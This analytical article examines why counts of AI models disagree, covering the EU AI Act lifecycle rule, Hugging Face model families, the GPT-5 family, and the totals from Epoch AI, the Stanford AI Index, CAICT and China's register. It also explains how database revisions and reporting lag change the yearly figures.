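Providers that placed models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make them comply with the EU AI Act. Clifford Chance thinks the lifecycle rule supports an argument that an old model keeps that extra time even after its developer modifies it. A company could therefore have a financial reason to present an update as the same model to the regulator and as a new one to its customers.

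The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them and revise them as the technology and the market change.

### Families on Hugging Face

A repository avoids these questions by counting every upload. This requires no committee or compute estimates, and it includes models that no curator would notice. But a large share of the uploads may be small alterations of the same few models. Users also upload copies in other file formats, or at lower numerical precision to run on cheaper machines, and each copy adds one to the total.

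*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, by Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, arranged the uploads into family trees and compared related models much as a biologist compares organisms, treating details in the metadata and model cards (the pages where uploaders describe their models) as inherited traits. The families varied enormously in size and shape. Members of a family resembled each other, as expected, but two models fine-tuned from the same parent tended to be more alike than either was to the parent.

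This pattern is consistent with many people making the same changes to a popular model, for instance to adapt it to the same task. It would be odd if each fine-tune were a small random departure from the original. A count of a thousand fine-tunes of one base model therefore likely represents far fewer than a thousand distinct ideas.

The study also found that model cards become shorter further down the family tree and rely more on templates and automatically generated text. Derivatives, the models for which a counter most needs documentation, therefore have the least. An earlier study, *Exploring the Carbon Footprint of Hugging Face's ML Models* (2023), found that almost 30% of models on the site had no tags, so the researchers could not tell what kind of models they were.

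The share of Hugging Face models that declare a parent is only a minimum estimate of the share that are derivatives. A declared parent is good evidence that a model is a derivative, but a missing one is weak evidence that it is original, because the uploader may not have filled in the field. The declared share will also change if Hugging Face makes declaring a parent easier, even if people build models the same way.

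### Counting the GPT-5 family

OpenAI's GPT-5 shows how far apart these rules can be. Epoch AI's data on the Capabilities Index include at least 14 members of the family, released over eight and a half months:

| Release date | Models |
|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano |
| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro |
| 13 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro |
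| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Pro |
| 17 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 nano |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 Pro |

The 14 names take up at least 27 rows in the data because Epoch AI tested some of the models in several ways. GPT-5.2 has four rows, one for each level of reasoning effort from low to extra high, so counting rows would mistakenly count it as four models.

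| Rule | Models in the family |
|---|---|
| Every row of test results | 27 |
| Same name and same release date | 14 |
| Leave out smaller siblings | 10 to 12 |
| Most compute, plus others notable in their own right | 1 to 14, perhaps 9 |
| Distinct training runs | Unknown, probably 3 to 14 |
| EU guidelines | Unknown, 1 to 14 |
| Uploads of the weights by OpenAI | 0 |

Leaving out the mini and nano models reduces the total to 10. A strict reading of the old "Exclude" rule would keep GPT-5.4 mini and nano, for a total of 12, because the rule was meant for families introduced together and OpenAI released those two models 12 days after GPT-5.4.

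Epoch AI's current rule is the hardest to apply. The data include a compute estimate only for the original GPT-5, so they don't show which version used the most. If staff treated all 14 models as one family and found no others notable, the count would be one. But most of the later releases could qualify on performance. Of the 11 models released after the first day, eight scored higher on the index than every family member released on an earlier date, and adding GPT-5 itself gives nine. The exceptions are GPT-5.1, which scored 149.84 against GPT-5's 150.00, and the two small versions of GPT-5.4. Some of the improvements are slight. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by about half a point, well within the margin of error. A model can also be notable without a high score, so nine is a guess at how the rule might work out and may not match what Epoch AI decided.

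OpenAI has not disclosed the number of training runs. There were probably at least three if it trained each of the three sizes separately. It could have post-trained every later version from those three, trained each one from scratch, or done some of each. The EU's count depends on the same undisclosed information, and if OpenAI derived the smaller sizes from the large model, it might argue that they belong to the same lifecycle.

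The last row shows zero because Hugging Face counts only what people upload, and OpenAI sells access to the GPT-5 models through an API without publishing their weights. The total therefore counts a hobbyist's small fine-tune as one model but includes none of the GPT-5 family.

Parentage is easier to establish in an open family, but the totals still differ. Epoch AI's data list the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 separately, so V3, the original R1 and the update count as three models by name and date but as one by training run. Epoch AI estimates the update's total compute at 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP. If an outside company had built on V3 and reached the same total, its work would pass the EU's one-third test only if it used more than 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the total.

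### OpenAI's 19 notable models

Stanford HAI's AI Index shows the effect on published totals most clearly. The 2026 edition credits OpenAI with 19 of the 95 notable models released in 2025, ahead of Google with 12 and Alibaba with 11. Taken at face value, OpenAI's output nearly tripled from the seven models the previous edition counted for 2024.

The AI Index does not name the 19 models or indicate which are variants, so the breakdown is unknown. Epoch AI's public data include the base-model field, but Epoch AI updates the file every day, and the AI Index used a copy from 12 February 2026. Today's file could show which OpenAI models from 2025 are listed as notable now, but not necessarily which were listed on that date.

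OpenAI's known releases do make it likely that the 19 include variants. Epoch AI's data and OpenAI's own round-up of the year for developers yield at least 16 models for 2025, which fall into seven product lines:

| Line | Releases in 2025 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro |
| o3 | o3, o3-mini, o3-pro |
| Sora 2 (video) | Sora 2, Sora 2 Pro |
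| GPT-4.5 | GPT-4.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 |
| o4 | o4-mini |
| gpt-oss (open weights) | gpt-oss-120b |

These are not necessarily among the 19, and OpenAI released other models that year. But to reach 19 without counting variants, OpenAI would have needed 12 more separate lines, all notable. A yearly count could also place o3 in either 2024 or 2025, because Epoch AI gives it a publication date of 20 December 2024, when OpenAI first announced it, and a release date of 16 April 2025.

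The comparison with seven is even weaker because the two numbers come from different copies of the database. The earlier edition's copy dates from soon after OpenAI's late-2024 releases, so Epoch AI had little time to record them and may have added more since. A fair comparison would count both years from the same copy, using the same rule for variants.

How variants are counted could also change the rankings. If OpenAI's 19 models were counted as seven, it would fall behind Google and Alibaba, and the US total would drop from 50 to 38, against China's 30. But it would be unfair to adjust only OpenAI's count, since Google and Alibaba also release model families. Their counts would shrink too, though it is just as unclear by how much.

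The year-on-year change is more sensitive than the rankings to how variants are counted. Stanford HAI reports that developers released 95 notable models in 2025, down from 98 in 2024. OpenAI alone released more than three GPT-5 variants between August and December 2025. Depending on how many of those Epoch AI had marked as notable, counting this family differently could have turned the reported decline into a rise or made it several times larger.

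## What do other lists count, and how far apart are their totals?

Excluding variants of base models lowers Epoch AI's yearly total by about a fifth. Switching to another organisation's list can change the total far more, partly because some lists don't count models at all.

### Other hand-picked lists

Ecosystem Graphs, the Stanford list behind the AI Index's foundation-model figures, has grown since its launch in March 2023. In a second paper, from 2024, Bommasani and colleagues reported that it held 359 models, 112 datasets and 97 applications from 117 organisations. Maintainers check new papers on the preprint site arXiv by hand every day. They also follow the blogs, social media accounts and press coverage of developers they already know. Outsiders can propose an entry through a form or on GitHub, and a maintainer checks it before it is published.

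The list has no numerical threshold. A model should be socially salient, have outsized impact or represent a broader class, and the maintainers give the example of including at least one music model. They describe the first condition as "especially subjective" and are generally willing to add a model if someone asks. South Korean government representatives asked because the list was missing Korean models that the English-language press had not covered.

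An entry usually covers a family of models, so all sizes of Llama 3 share one, though the maintainers can split an entry if the difference between models matters. Each entry has a creation date. The AI Index adds the countries itself, based on the authors' affiliations.

It is unclear how actively Stanford still maintains the list. In 2024 the maintainers updated it weekly, but they warned that their own work would fall further short as the field grew. They saw more than 50 new assets in one week of May 2024. At that rate, developers would release as many assets in 12 weeks as the whole list then held.

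Alan Thompson's *Models Table* (2026), on the website LifeArchitect.ai, lists more than 800 "large language models". Thompson explains what each column means but gives no rule for which models to include. One column marks whether the public can use the model, and its values include "held in lab and never released", so an announcement is enough for a model to be listed. The table also uses the label "large language model" loosely, since it includes MotionLM, a model from the self-driving company Waymo, and MACE-MP-0, a Cambridge model with fewer than five million parameters.

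A row in Thompson's list can cover one size of a model or several. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b have separate rows, while the three sizes of Llama 2 share one. The GPT-5 family has eight rows up to GPT-5.5, compared with 14 names in Epoch AI's benchmark data, and only five models appear in both. Thompson leaves out the mini, nano and Pro versions but includes GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4-Cyber and GPT-5.5 Instant, which are not among Epoch AI's 14. Thompson dates models by month of announcement, so OpenAI's o3 appears twice, as "o3-preview" in 2024 and as o3 in 2025. Each model is credited to a lab, not a country.

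People who test and rank models also produce lists. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, for example, counts each combination of name and release date as one entry. *Kimi K2 (Jul 2025)*, an Epoch AI page about one Chinese model, gives the total as 247 tracked models, about one-fifteenth of the number in Epoch AI's main database. A model needs benchmark results to get a score, so the total depends on which models people thought worth testing.

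### Two Chinese totals

The most quoted worldwide figure comes from China. Xinhua's *China tops global AI model count, over 1,500 large models released* (2025) reported in July 2025 that developers worldwide had launched 3,755 large models, 1,509 of them Chinese. Xinhua attributes the numbers to information presented at a Shanghai conference. Yicai Global (2025), a business news service, attributes the Chinese figure to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry.

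CAICT does not seem to have published a definition of "large", a rule for counting variants or the names of the models. It probably didn't use a threshold of 10^23 FLOP, because its total is more than 11 times the 324 models that Epoch AI had identified at that threshold by May 2025. A lower bar, such as a modest minimum number of parameters, could more easily produce a total in the thousands.

The definition may also have changed. In July 2024, China Daily (2024) reported an earlier CAICT total of 1,328 "AI large language models" worldwide. If both figures measure the same thing, developers released about 2,400 more models in roughly a year. Thompson's table has only about 250 models for all of 2024. A broader definition in 2025 could explain part of the jump, but this is unclear because Xinhua wrote of large AI models and Yicai Global of large language models.

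There seems to be no newer worldwide total. China Daily (2026) reported on CAICT's figures in August 2026, but it gave a count of companies, with more than 6,600 AI firms in China.

China's official register of public services is much better defined, and companies file their own entries, so nobody has to search for candidates. Each entry carries the date of its filing, which may not be close to the model's release date. Local authorities handle part of the process, so cities can publish their own tallies.

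CAICT counted 1,509 Chinese models by July 2025, but the register had only 748 filed services at the end of that year. A company may have nothing to file if it trains a model for its own use or publishes the weights without running a service, and one service may use several models. Either could explain the difference, as could a broad definition of a large model in CAICT's count.

The separate local tally of applications that call an already filed model can make the register look bigger than it is. In January 2026 the Beijing Municipal Government reported 147 such applications in the city and said Beijing had 35% of all filings and applications combined. Since Beijing had 30% of the filings, there were probably about 300 applications nationwide. By October there were 955 nationwide. Adding them to the 1,245 filed services gives 2,200, but the applications add no new models.

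### Uploads presented as models

Hugging Face has no admission rule and doesn't search for models to list. Each entry's date is when someone created the repository, which can be long after the model was trained. The entry is listed under the account that uploaded it, even if that account only copied someone else's work.

People have still used the Hugging Face count as a world total. *Global AI Model Trends 2025* (2025), by the market research firm TechInsights, used the models registered there to project that there would be over 2.5 million AI models worldwide by the end of 2025. This was a reasonable forecast of repositories, since Wu and colleagues found 2.67 million at the end of February 2026, but repositories are not distinct models.

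Another problem with the breakdown by type is that its percentages seem to describe only about a third of the site. TechInsights counted 404,464 language models, or 62% of the total, and 125,116 vision models, or 19%. Both imply a total of about 650,000, but Wu and colleagues found 1.9 million repositories created before September 2025. The remaining repositories may have had no label for the task they perform.

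### The totals side by side

| List | Total | Date or year | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, notable models | 95 | 2025 | One year | Models |
| Epoch AI, notable models | 1,128 | November 2026 | Cumulative | Models |
| Epoch AI, whole database | 3,731 | November 2026 | Cumulative | Models |
| Epoch AI, Capabilities Index | 247 | 2026 | Cumulative | Models, by name and release date |
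| Ecosystem Graphs | 149 | 2023 | One year | Models, mostly by family |
| Ecosystem Graphs | 359 | 2024 | Cumulative | Models, mostly by family |
| *Models Table* | About 240 | 2025 | One year | Models |
| *Models Table* | Over 800 | 2026 | Cumulative | Models |
| CAICT | 3,755 | July 2025 | Cumulative | "Large models", undefined |
| China's register | 446 | 2025 | One year | Services |
| China's register | 1,245 | October 2026 | Cumulative | Services |
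| Hugging Face | 2,669,509 | February 2026 | Cumulative | Uploads |

The largest cumulative total is more than 10,000 times the smallest. Without Hugging Face, the ratio falls to about 15. For 2025 alone, the register's count is nearly five times the number of notable models, but the register covers services in one country, while the notable list covers models from all countries.

Some of the totals are close by coincidence. CAICT's 3,755 is within 1% of Epoch AI's 3,731, but CAICT's figure is 16 months older and is supposed to cover only large models. Epoch AI's database goes back to the 1950s and includes many small ones.

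A longer list doesn't necessarily include everything on a shorter one, either. Thompson's table names about 240 models for 2025, two and a half times as many as the notable list, but only 12 are from OpenAI, which had 19 notable models that year. At least seven of OpenAI's notable models are therefore missing from the table. Pro versions and video models are likely candidates, since Thompson's rows for that year include neither GPT-5 Pro nor Sora 2.

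The figures for Ecosystem Graphs and Thompson's table may not measure the same thing. The first column comes from a Stanford AI Index chart based on a copy of Ecosystem Graphs from early January 2024. The second is a count of the names in Thompson's table in 2026.

| Year | Ecosystem Graphs | *Models Table* |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020 | 2 | 5 |
| 2021 | 27 | 25 |
| 2022 | 72 | 59 |
| 2023 | 149 | 149 |

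The totals for 2023 are identical. It would be easy to conclude that both lists had found nearly everything, but the figures for individual developers don't match:

| Developer, 2023 | Ecosystem Graphs | *Models Table* |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 11 | 8 |
| Microsoft | 9 | 14 |
| OpenAI | 7 | 3 |
| Anthropic | 4 | 2 |

At least five of the Microsoft models in Thompson's table have no entry of their own in Ecosystem Graphs, and at least four of the OpenAI models in Ecosystem Graphs have no row in Thompson's table. Some of these differences come from how the lists treat model families. For example, Thompson lists Microsoft's Phi-1, Phi-1.5 and Phi-2 separately, while Stanford's maintainers might have merged them. Ecosystem Graphs also covers image, video and music models, which Thompson mostly leaves out. The errors and differences in scope happened to cancel out in the total.

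### Why 2023 had 89 notable models and 149 foundation models

The two AI Index figures for 2023 are easier to compare, because the same report gives both and breaks them down in the same way. Of the five choices, the date of the copy and the treatment of model families explain little of the gap, because the databases were copied within days of each other and both lists generally prefer one entry per family. The remaining possible explanations are the admission rule, the search and, for the breakdown, the attribution to sectors.

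| Sector | Notable models | Foundation models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 51 | 108 | +57 |
| Academia | 15 | 28 | +13 |
| Industry and academia jointly | 21 | 9 | −12 |
| Government | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| Total | 89 | 149 | +60 |

Industry appears to account for 57 of the 60 extra models, but this is probably an overestimate. Epoch AI's guide from early 2024 classes a model as joint if companies and universities each supplied at least 30% of the authors. The AI Index gives no such rule for foundation models, so a paper by company researchers with a few university co-authors might count as joint in one column and as industry in the other. Adding industry and joint models together avoids this problem, and gives 72 notable models and 117 foundation models with company involvement. The difference is 45, or three quarters of the gap.

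Small developers seem to have produced many of the additional models. The 15 organisations with the most foundation models in 2023 had 81 between them. At least 68 therefore came from other organisations, none of which released more than two. Developers published the weights of 98 of the 149 models.

A typical model on the Stanford list but not on Epoch AI's notable list might be a start-up's general-purpose language model with open weights and respectable but unremarkable scores. It is broad enough to be a foundation model, but few such models could meet Epoch AI's notability criteria within months of release. Under the rules of early 2024, a high training cost did not yet help a model qualify. The music model that Stanford's maintainers might add to represent its class could fail for the same reasons.

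Models on the notable list but not Stanford's tend to be good at one thing. GraphCast, for example, forecasts the weather and isn't a general base for other tasks as GPT-4 is. Another example would be a small university model that set a record in a narrow branch of image recognition. The AI Index notes that not all notable models are foundation models.

The AI Index doesn't give the number of models on both lists, but the totals limit how many there could be. If every notable model were also on the Stanford list, the two would share 89 models and Stanford's would have 60 more. If they shared none, they would list 238 different models in total. Both extremes are unrealistic, since GPT-4 and Llama 2 are in both databases and some notable models are too specialised for Stanford's. If the lists had 45 models in common, for instance, 104 would be only on Stanford's and 44 only on Epoch AI's. That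 would make 148 models on just one list, more than twice the difference of 60 between the totals.

The overlap between the two lists may be far from complete, since France had a part in eight notable models in 2023 but only one foundation model. The AI Index words its country rule slightly differently for the two lists, which may explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

### How the lists borrow from one another

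Besides Ecosystem Graphs and Hugging Face, Epoch AI's early guide lists seven sources where staff had found at least one model. They include Thompson's table, a leaderboard of Chinese language models, and Papers With Code, a website that matched research papers with their code and benchmark results.

A newer version of the guide's acknowledgements, in documentation by Owen and Rahman, adds a forecasting database and a feed of papers on AI in biology. Consulting other lists is legitimate because a list-maker who ignored them would miss more models, and Epoch AI says openly where it looked.

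In February 2024, Epoch AI added a checkbox to its database that marks foundation models, using Stanford's data. A count of foundation models based on that checkbox is therefore not fully independent of Stanford's count.

Borrowing also affects attempts to estimate how many models both lists have missed. Ecologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch and mark some, release them, make a second catch and see how many of those fish already have marks. The total is roughly the size of the first catch times the size of the second, divided by the number caught twice. Suppose that two lists with the same admission rule have 100 models each and share 50:

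100 × 100 / 50 = 200 models in all

Now suppose that the second compiler had copied 25 of those 50 from the first list and would not have found them otherwise. Only 75 of the second list's models, and 25 of the shared ones, came from a separate search:

100 × 75 / 25 = 300 models in all

Ignoring the copying would make each list appear to cover half of the field, when the first covered a third. Famous models also make lists look more complete than they are. Any compiler will find GPT-4, so famous models appear on every list even when no one copies, and they are little help in estimating how many obscure ones are missing.

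Reports that use the same list can also appear to confirm each other. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), like the AI Index, drew on Ecosystem Graphs for its September 2023 report on the market, so any agreement between the two may only reflect their shared source. They can also seem to disagree. The CMA found that 42% of the tracked models had open weights, whereas the AI Index reports 66%. The CMA's figure covers the models tracked up to that point, while the AI Index's covers only those released in 2023.

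News reports also make one count look like several. China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025) cites Xinhua for its figures, so the two articles provide only one piece of evidence for CAICT's total.

### Separating definitions from missed models

Some of the totals differ because the lists count different things. Even with a perfect search, Epoch AI's total would stay far below Hugging Face's, because most Hugging Face uploads are not models Epoch AI wants to count. China's register counts services, so it would not match a list of Chinese models even if every company filed on time.

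The databases also miss some models. The request from South Korea confirms the AI Index's warning about gaps in Ecosystem Graphs, and Epoch AI says its own database will inevitably lack some models.

For most pairs of lists, differences in definition and in search both affect the totals, and the totals alone can't separate the two effects. Separating them would require the names on both lists at the same date and a way to match different spellings and versions of the same model. It would also help to know which candidates the compilers considered and rejected, to distinguish models they judged unimportant from models they never came across.

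The data for the 89 and the 149 probably still exist. Ecosystem Graphs keeps its full editing history on GitHub, so anyone should be able to reconstruct the list as it stood in early January 2024. Epoch AI's guide describes a script that saved a copy of the whole database to the organisation's own storage on the first day of every month. The AI Index took its copy on 1 January 2024, so there should be a backup from the same day. If Epoch AI published it, a researcher could look up each of the 149 foundation models and sort them into three groups:

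1. Models that Epoch AI had marked as notable, which are the overlap.
2. Models in the database but not marked. These are mostly differences of definition, though staff may not have got round to assessing some of them.
3. Models not in the database at all. Epoch AI's entry tests are easy to pass, so it had probably missed nearly all of these.

The reverse comparison would need more judgement, because if a notable model were missing from Ecosystem Graphs, someone would have to decide whether it was too specialised to be a foundation model or Stanford's maintainers had overlooked it.

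Outsiders can't check CAICT's total of 3,755 models in this way unless the institute publishes the names. Without the names, they can't tell whether the total counts the three sizes of Llama 2, for example, as one model, as three or not at all.

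## Why does the count for a past year keep changing?

Epoch AI keeps adding models to its database and reconsidering the ones already there, so the number of notable models for any past year depends on when someone looks. Stanford HAI takes a fresh copy for each edition of the AI Index, so the totals for a given year differ between editions, sometimes by enough to reverse a trend.

This happened most recently in spring 2026. In April, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) gave a total of 95 notable models for 2025, based on a copy of the database dated 12 February. The corrected version that replaced it uses a copy from 22 April and gives 102. Both versions give 98 for 2024, so a fall of three models became a rise of four. Stanford HAI updated the charts, but the text still says that 2025 had fewer releases than 2024.

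### The revisions so far

The table follows four years through successive copies of the database.

| Year of release | First published count | Copy of 17 March 2025 | Copy of 12 February 2026 | Copy of 22 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 38 | 86 | 91 | 91 |
| 2023 | 89 | 105 | 119 | 119 |
| 2024 | 61 | 61 | 98 | 98 |
| 2025 | 95 | – | 95 | 102 |

The first count for 2022 comes from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023*, which called the models "significant machine learning systems". It listed 32 from industry, three from academia, two from research collectives and one from a collaboration between companies and universities. The total of 38 is 42% of the number Epoch AI now lists for 2022. The first count for 2023 was 75% of the current figure, and the first count for 2024 was 62%.

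The first counts for 2022 and 2023 are sums from a chart that groups models by sector, while the later counts are totals from a chart that groups them by how developers released them. Stanford HAI warns that the two kinds of chart may not match, because Epoch AI has not recorded a release type for every model. The mismatch is probably small, since the two charts' totals match for 2024 in the 2025 edition and for 2025 in both versions of the 2026 edition.

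Estimates of how many notable models are variants also depend on which copy of the database is used. Epoch AI counted 70 base models for 2023. That is about a fifth fewer than the 89 models in the January 2024 copy, but a third fewer than the 105 in the March 2025 copy, which is much closer in date to Epoch AI's count.

### Why models reach the list late

Epoch AI adds some models late because nobody there had found them sooner. The delays can be much longer than the few months Epoch AI describes as typical for less prominent models. Between March 2025 and February 2026, the total for 2023 rose by 14, so Epoch AI added at least 14 of that year's models to the notable list more than 14 months after the year ended. At least five models from 2022 took more than two years to be added.

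Other models may have already been in the database but needed time to gain enough citations or users to count as notable. A developer or journalist may also reveal a model's training cost or number of users long after its release. These models can't be distinguished from the ones Epoch AI found late using the totals alone. Someone with the March 2025 copy of the database could tell them apart for 2024 by looking up each model added to that year's notable list since then. If the model was in that copy but not marked as notable, Epoch AI had already found it by March 2025.

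Late additions also include models from well-known developers. In March 2025 the AI Index credited Nvidia with 17 notable models for 2014–24. By February 2026 Nvidia's count was 29 for 2014–25, including two from 2025, so the count for the earlier years had risen by ten. OpenAI's count for those earlier years rose by four.

#### South Korea's three extra models

Models can also be added to the list after a government asks for a recheck, as happened with the 2026 edition. Stanford HAI released the report on 13 April with five South Korean models for 2025. *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* (The Asia Business Daily, 2026) reports that ten days later the Ministry of Science and ICT announced that Stanford would raise the number to eight after the ministry asked it to check again. Digital Today (2026) reported that the ministry considered the missing models omissions.

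Four of the eight models are from LG AI Research, and Upstage, NC AI, SK Telecom and Naver Cloud have one each. LG already had four in the first version, so the three additions must come from the other companies. All five entrants in a government programme to build domestic foundation models are now on the list.

The ministry may well have been right about all three. But countries whose officials check the AI Index and complain will end up with more complete coverage than others. In the index's 2025 edition, Stanford HAI invited readers to report models missing from particular countries.

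#### Filling in countries

The correction also changed the country figures by more than the new models can easily explain. The total rose by seven, but the US gained nine, China five, South Korea three and Singapore one, for a combined 18. A model with authors in two countries counts once for each, which could account for some of the difference.

Missing data probably account for much of the rest. In the February copy, the chart's country counts added up to 89 for 95 models, so at least six models had no recorded country or came from one the chart left out. In the April copy, the country counts added up to 107 for 102 models. Epoch AI or Stanford HAI had apparently filled in countries for some models already on the list. A country's count for a recent year can therefore rise even if nobody finds another model.

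### Testing for reporting lag

If models take a long time to reach the list, the newest years will seem to have fewer models than they really did. Epoch AI found evidence of this when it compared its database with a year-old copy. As of May 2025, the yearly number of notable models with known training compute had fallen slightly since 2021. In the older copy, the fall began even earlier. A real decline would start in the same year in both copies, whereas reporting lag would make the start shift to a later year as staff added missing data.

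Epoch AI concluded that the fall was mostly due to coverage but might be partly real. Some models may also stay missing from its series over time, because leading developers had been publishing fewer training details. This made compute harder to estimate, and the series counted only models with an estimate.

Forecasts of the number of models depend a good deal on the size of the lag. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the number of notable models with known compute grows by 18% a year, the average since 2010, and reaches 162 in 2030. Its most aggressive scenario treats the whole decline since 2021 as lag and extends the 25% annual growth of 2010–2021, which gives 310 models in 2030, nearly twice as many.

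The AI Index's copies give a more mixed result on the same test. The number of notable models peaks in 2023 and falls in 2024 in both the March 2025 and February 2026 copies, so the peak did not move to a later year in those 11 months. Part of the fall in 2024 may therefore be real, but 11 months may also have been too short for the peak to move, since the total for 2023 was still rising.

Some researchers deal with lag by ignoring the latest year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published in April 2025, fitted its forecast to 296 models from 2017–2023 and left out 2024 as probably incomplete. It put the database's lag at "a handful of months". That was too optimistic for the notable list as a whole, since 14 more models were later added even to the 2023 total. The forecast was less vulnerable to lag than a simple count would have been, because it was mainly about very large models,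 which Epoch AI tends to add quickly.

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) took the same precaution with research papers, but not with models. Its research and development chapter ends the publication counts at 2023, explaining that capturing all of a year's papers can take until the middle of the next year. The patent counts also stop at 2023. The model counts continue to 2024, using a copy taken 11 weeks after the year ended. A footnote warns that totals "might not exactly match" those in the previous edition, which understates a revision from 61 to 98.

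### Some past years have shrunk

Late additions can only increase a total, yet five of the yearly totals fell between the 2025 and 2026 editions.

| Year of release | March 2025 | February 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 32 | 33 | +1 |
| 2015 | 28 | 29 | +1 |
| 2016 | 50 | 49 | −1 |
| 2017 | 58 | 55 | −3 |
| 2018 | 51 | 37 | −14 |
| 2019 | 72 | 68 | −4 |
| 2020 | 54 | 50 | −4 |
| 2021 | 75 | 78 | +3 |

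The count for 2018 fell by more than a quarter. This is a net change, so the number of models removed may be higher, with new additions offsetting some of the removals.

Corrected dates are an unlikely explanation. If staff had moved 14 models out of 2018, other years should have gained them, but the totals for the two years on either side also fell. The figures for individual organisations suggest that models left the list. In March 2025, Google had 187 notable models for 2014–24. In February 2026, it had 191 for 2014–25, including 12 from 2025, which leaves 179 for the earlier period. Salesforce fell from 15 to 12 and UC Berkeley from 22 to 20, even with an extra year in the count. Moving a model from 2018 to 2019 would not have changed any of these totals, though correcting its authors' affiliations could have.

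The increase in Epoch AI's citation threshold from 1,000 to 5,000 is the obvious explanation, if staff applied the new threshold to old entries. The timing is possible, because the February 2026 copy dates from the period when the threshold changed. The slight increases for 2014 and 2015 also fit, because the best-known papers from those years have had longer to reach 5,000 citations.

A general rule explains the size of the 2018 fall less well, because it should affect neighbouring years to a similar degree, and 2017 and 2019 lost only seven models between them. Perhaps 2018 had unusually many borderline cases, or staff reviewed that year more thoroughly. They could also have merged duplicate entries or removed smaller members of model families.

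Stricter criteria are a plausible explanation for why some models disappeared, but Epoch AI's *Changelog* doesn't settle whether they are the cause. Comparing the two copies would show whether the missing models had between 1,000 and 5,000 citations and no other reason to be on the list.

Whatever the cause, the revisions make past growth look faster. In the March 2025 edition, the yearly total roughly doubled between 2018 and 2023, from 51 to 105. In the next edition, from February 2026, it more than tripled over the same period, from 37 to 119.

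### Why one report seemed to show both growth and decline

The AI Index's figures showed two opposite trends when the 2026 edition came out. Stanford HAI wrote that releases had fallen in every major geographic area in 2025. But the US had 50 notable models, up from 40 in the previous edition, and China had 30, up from 15. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported that China's count had doubled in a year while America's had grown more modestly.

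For example, the worldwide total for 2025 was 95 in the first version. Someone who compares it with the new edition's 2024 figure of 98 finds a small fall, while someone who compares it with the old edition's 2024 figure of 61 finds a rise of more than half.

The two methods can be applied to earlier years as well, using the copies from March 2025 and February 2026.

| Change | Both years from the February 2026 copy | Earlier year from March 2025, later year from February 2026 |
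|---|---|---|
| 2021 to 2022 | 78 to 91, up 17% | 75 to 91, up 21% |
| 2022 to 2023 | 91 to 119, up 31% | 86 to 119, up 38% |
| 2023 to 2024 | 119 to 98, down 18% | 105 to 98, down 7% |
| 2024 to 2025 | 98 to 95, down 3% | 61 to 95, up 56% |

The methods give roughly the same results for the older years because those totals were no longer changing much. Their results differ most for the newest pair of years, which is also the pair most likely to make the news.

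An advantage of comparing two years within one copy of Epoch AI's database is that both counts presumably follow the same rules. But Epoch AI has had 12 more months to add models from the earlier year, which biases the comparison towards showing a decline.

Comparing first counts across editions largely removes that bias, since Stanford HAI first counts each year's models about equally soon after the year ends. But the copy used for the first 2024 count dates from 76 days after the end of the year, and the one for 2025 from only 43 days after. That difference alone would make growth look slightly too slow. A larger problem is that Epoch AI's work changed between the two copies. If its staff had become better at finding new models, the first count would have risen even if developers had released no more models. Stricter criteria would have lowered it.

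The Next Web's comparison for China is weaker still. If Stanford HAI was right that China released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024, then the February 2026 copy must have had at least 31 Chinese models for 2024. China's count would then have doubled only because Epoch AI had added models for 2024. But Stanford HAI may not have checked its claim of a decline carefully, since it left the same sentence in the corrected version after the worldwide total had risen.

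The corrected figures make the growth across editions look even larger, although the releases of 2025 had not changed in the ten weeks between the two copies. The US count of 59 models for 2025 is 48% higher than the 40 in the 2025 edition, compared with 25% higher in the first version. China's count is now 35, an increase of 133% instead of 100%.

### Did releases really fall in 2024?

The 2025 edition reported a fall from 105 notable models in 2023 to 61 in 2024. Stanford HAI said the exact cause was hard to identify but suggested it might be a combination of larger training runs, increasingly complex technology and the difficulty of developing new approaches to modelling. It added that Epoch AI might overlook models from countries that receive less coverage.

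The fall that Stanford HAI was trying to explain has shrunk from 44 models to 21 in the February 2026 copy, where the total drops from 119 to 98. Counting each year at about the same length of time after it ended reduces the fall to seven models.

The technical explanations could still account for some of the remaining drop. Companies with a fixed supply of chips can train fewer models if each one needs more computing. But the same pressures should have continued in 2025, and the first count for 2025 was far higher than the first count for 2024. The corrected total for 2025 also already exceeds the latest figure for 2024. The AI Index gives no evidence that any of the three factors reduced the number of releases.

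The warning about overlooked countries has held up better, because a year later South Korea's ministry identified such gaps in the next set of figures. Lag is the simplest explanation for most of the original fall, though the edition didn't list it as a possible cause.

### A rough correction for 2025

Past revisions give a crude idea of how much the total for 2025 may rise. Dividing each year's second published count by its first gives a revision factor:

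2023: 105 / 89 = 1.18

2024: 98 / 61 = 1.61

Applying these factors to the first count for 2025 gives a range:

95 × 1.18 = 112

95 × 1.61 = 153

On this basis, the AI Index's next edition would show about 112 to 153 notable models for 2025. The corrected total of 102 already includes ten weeks of revisions, so multiplying it by the same factors would count those revisions twice.

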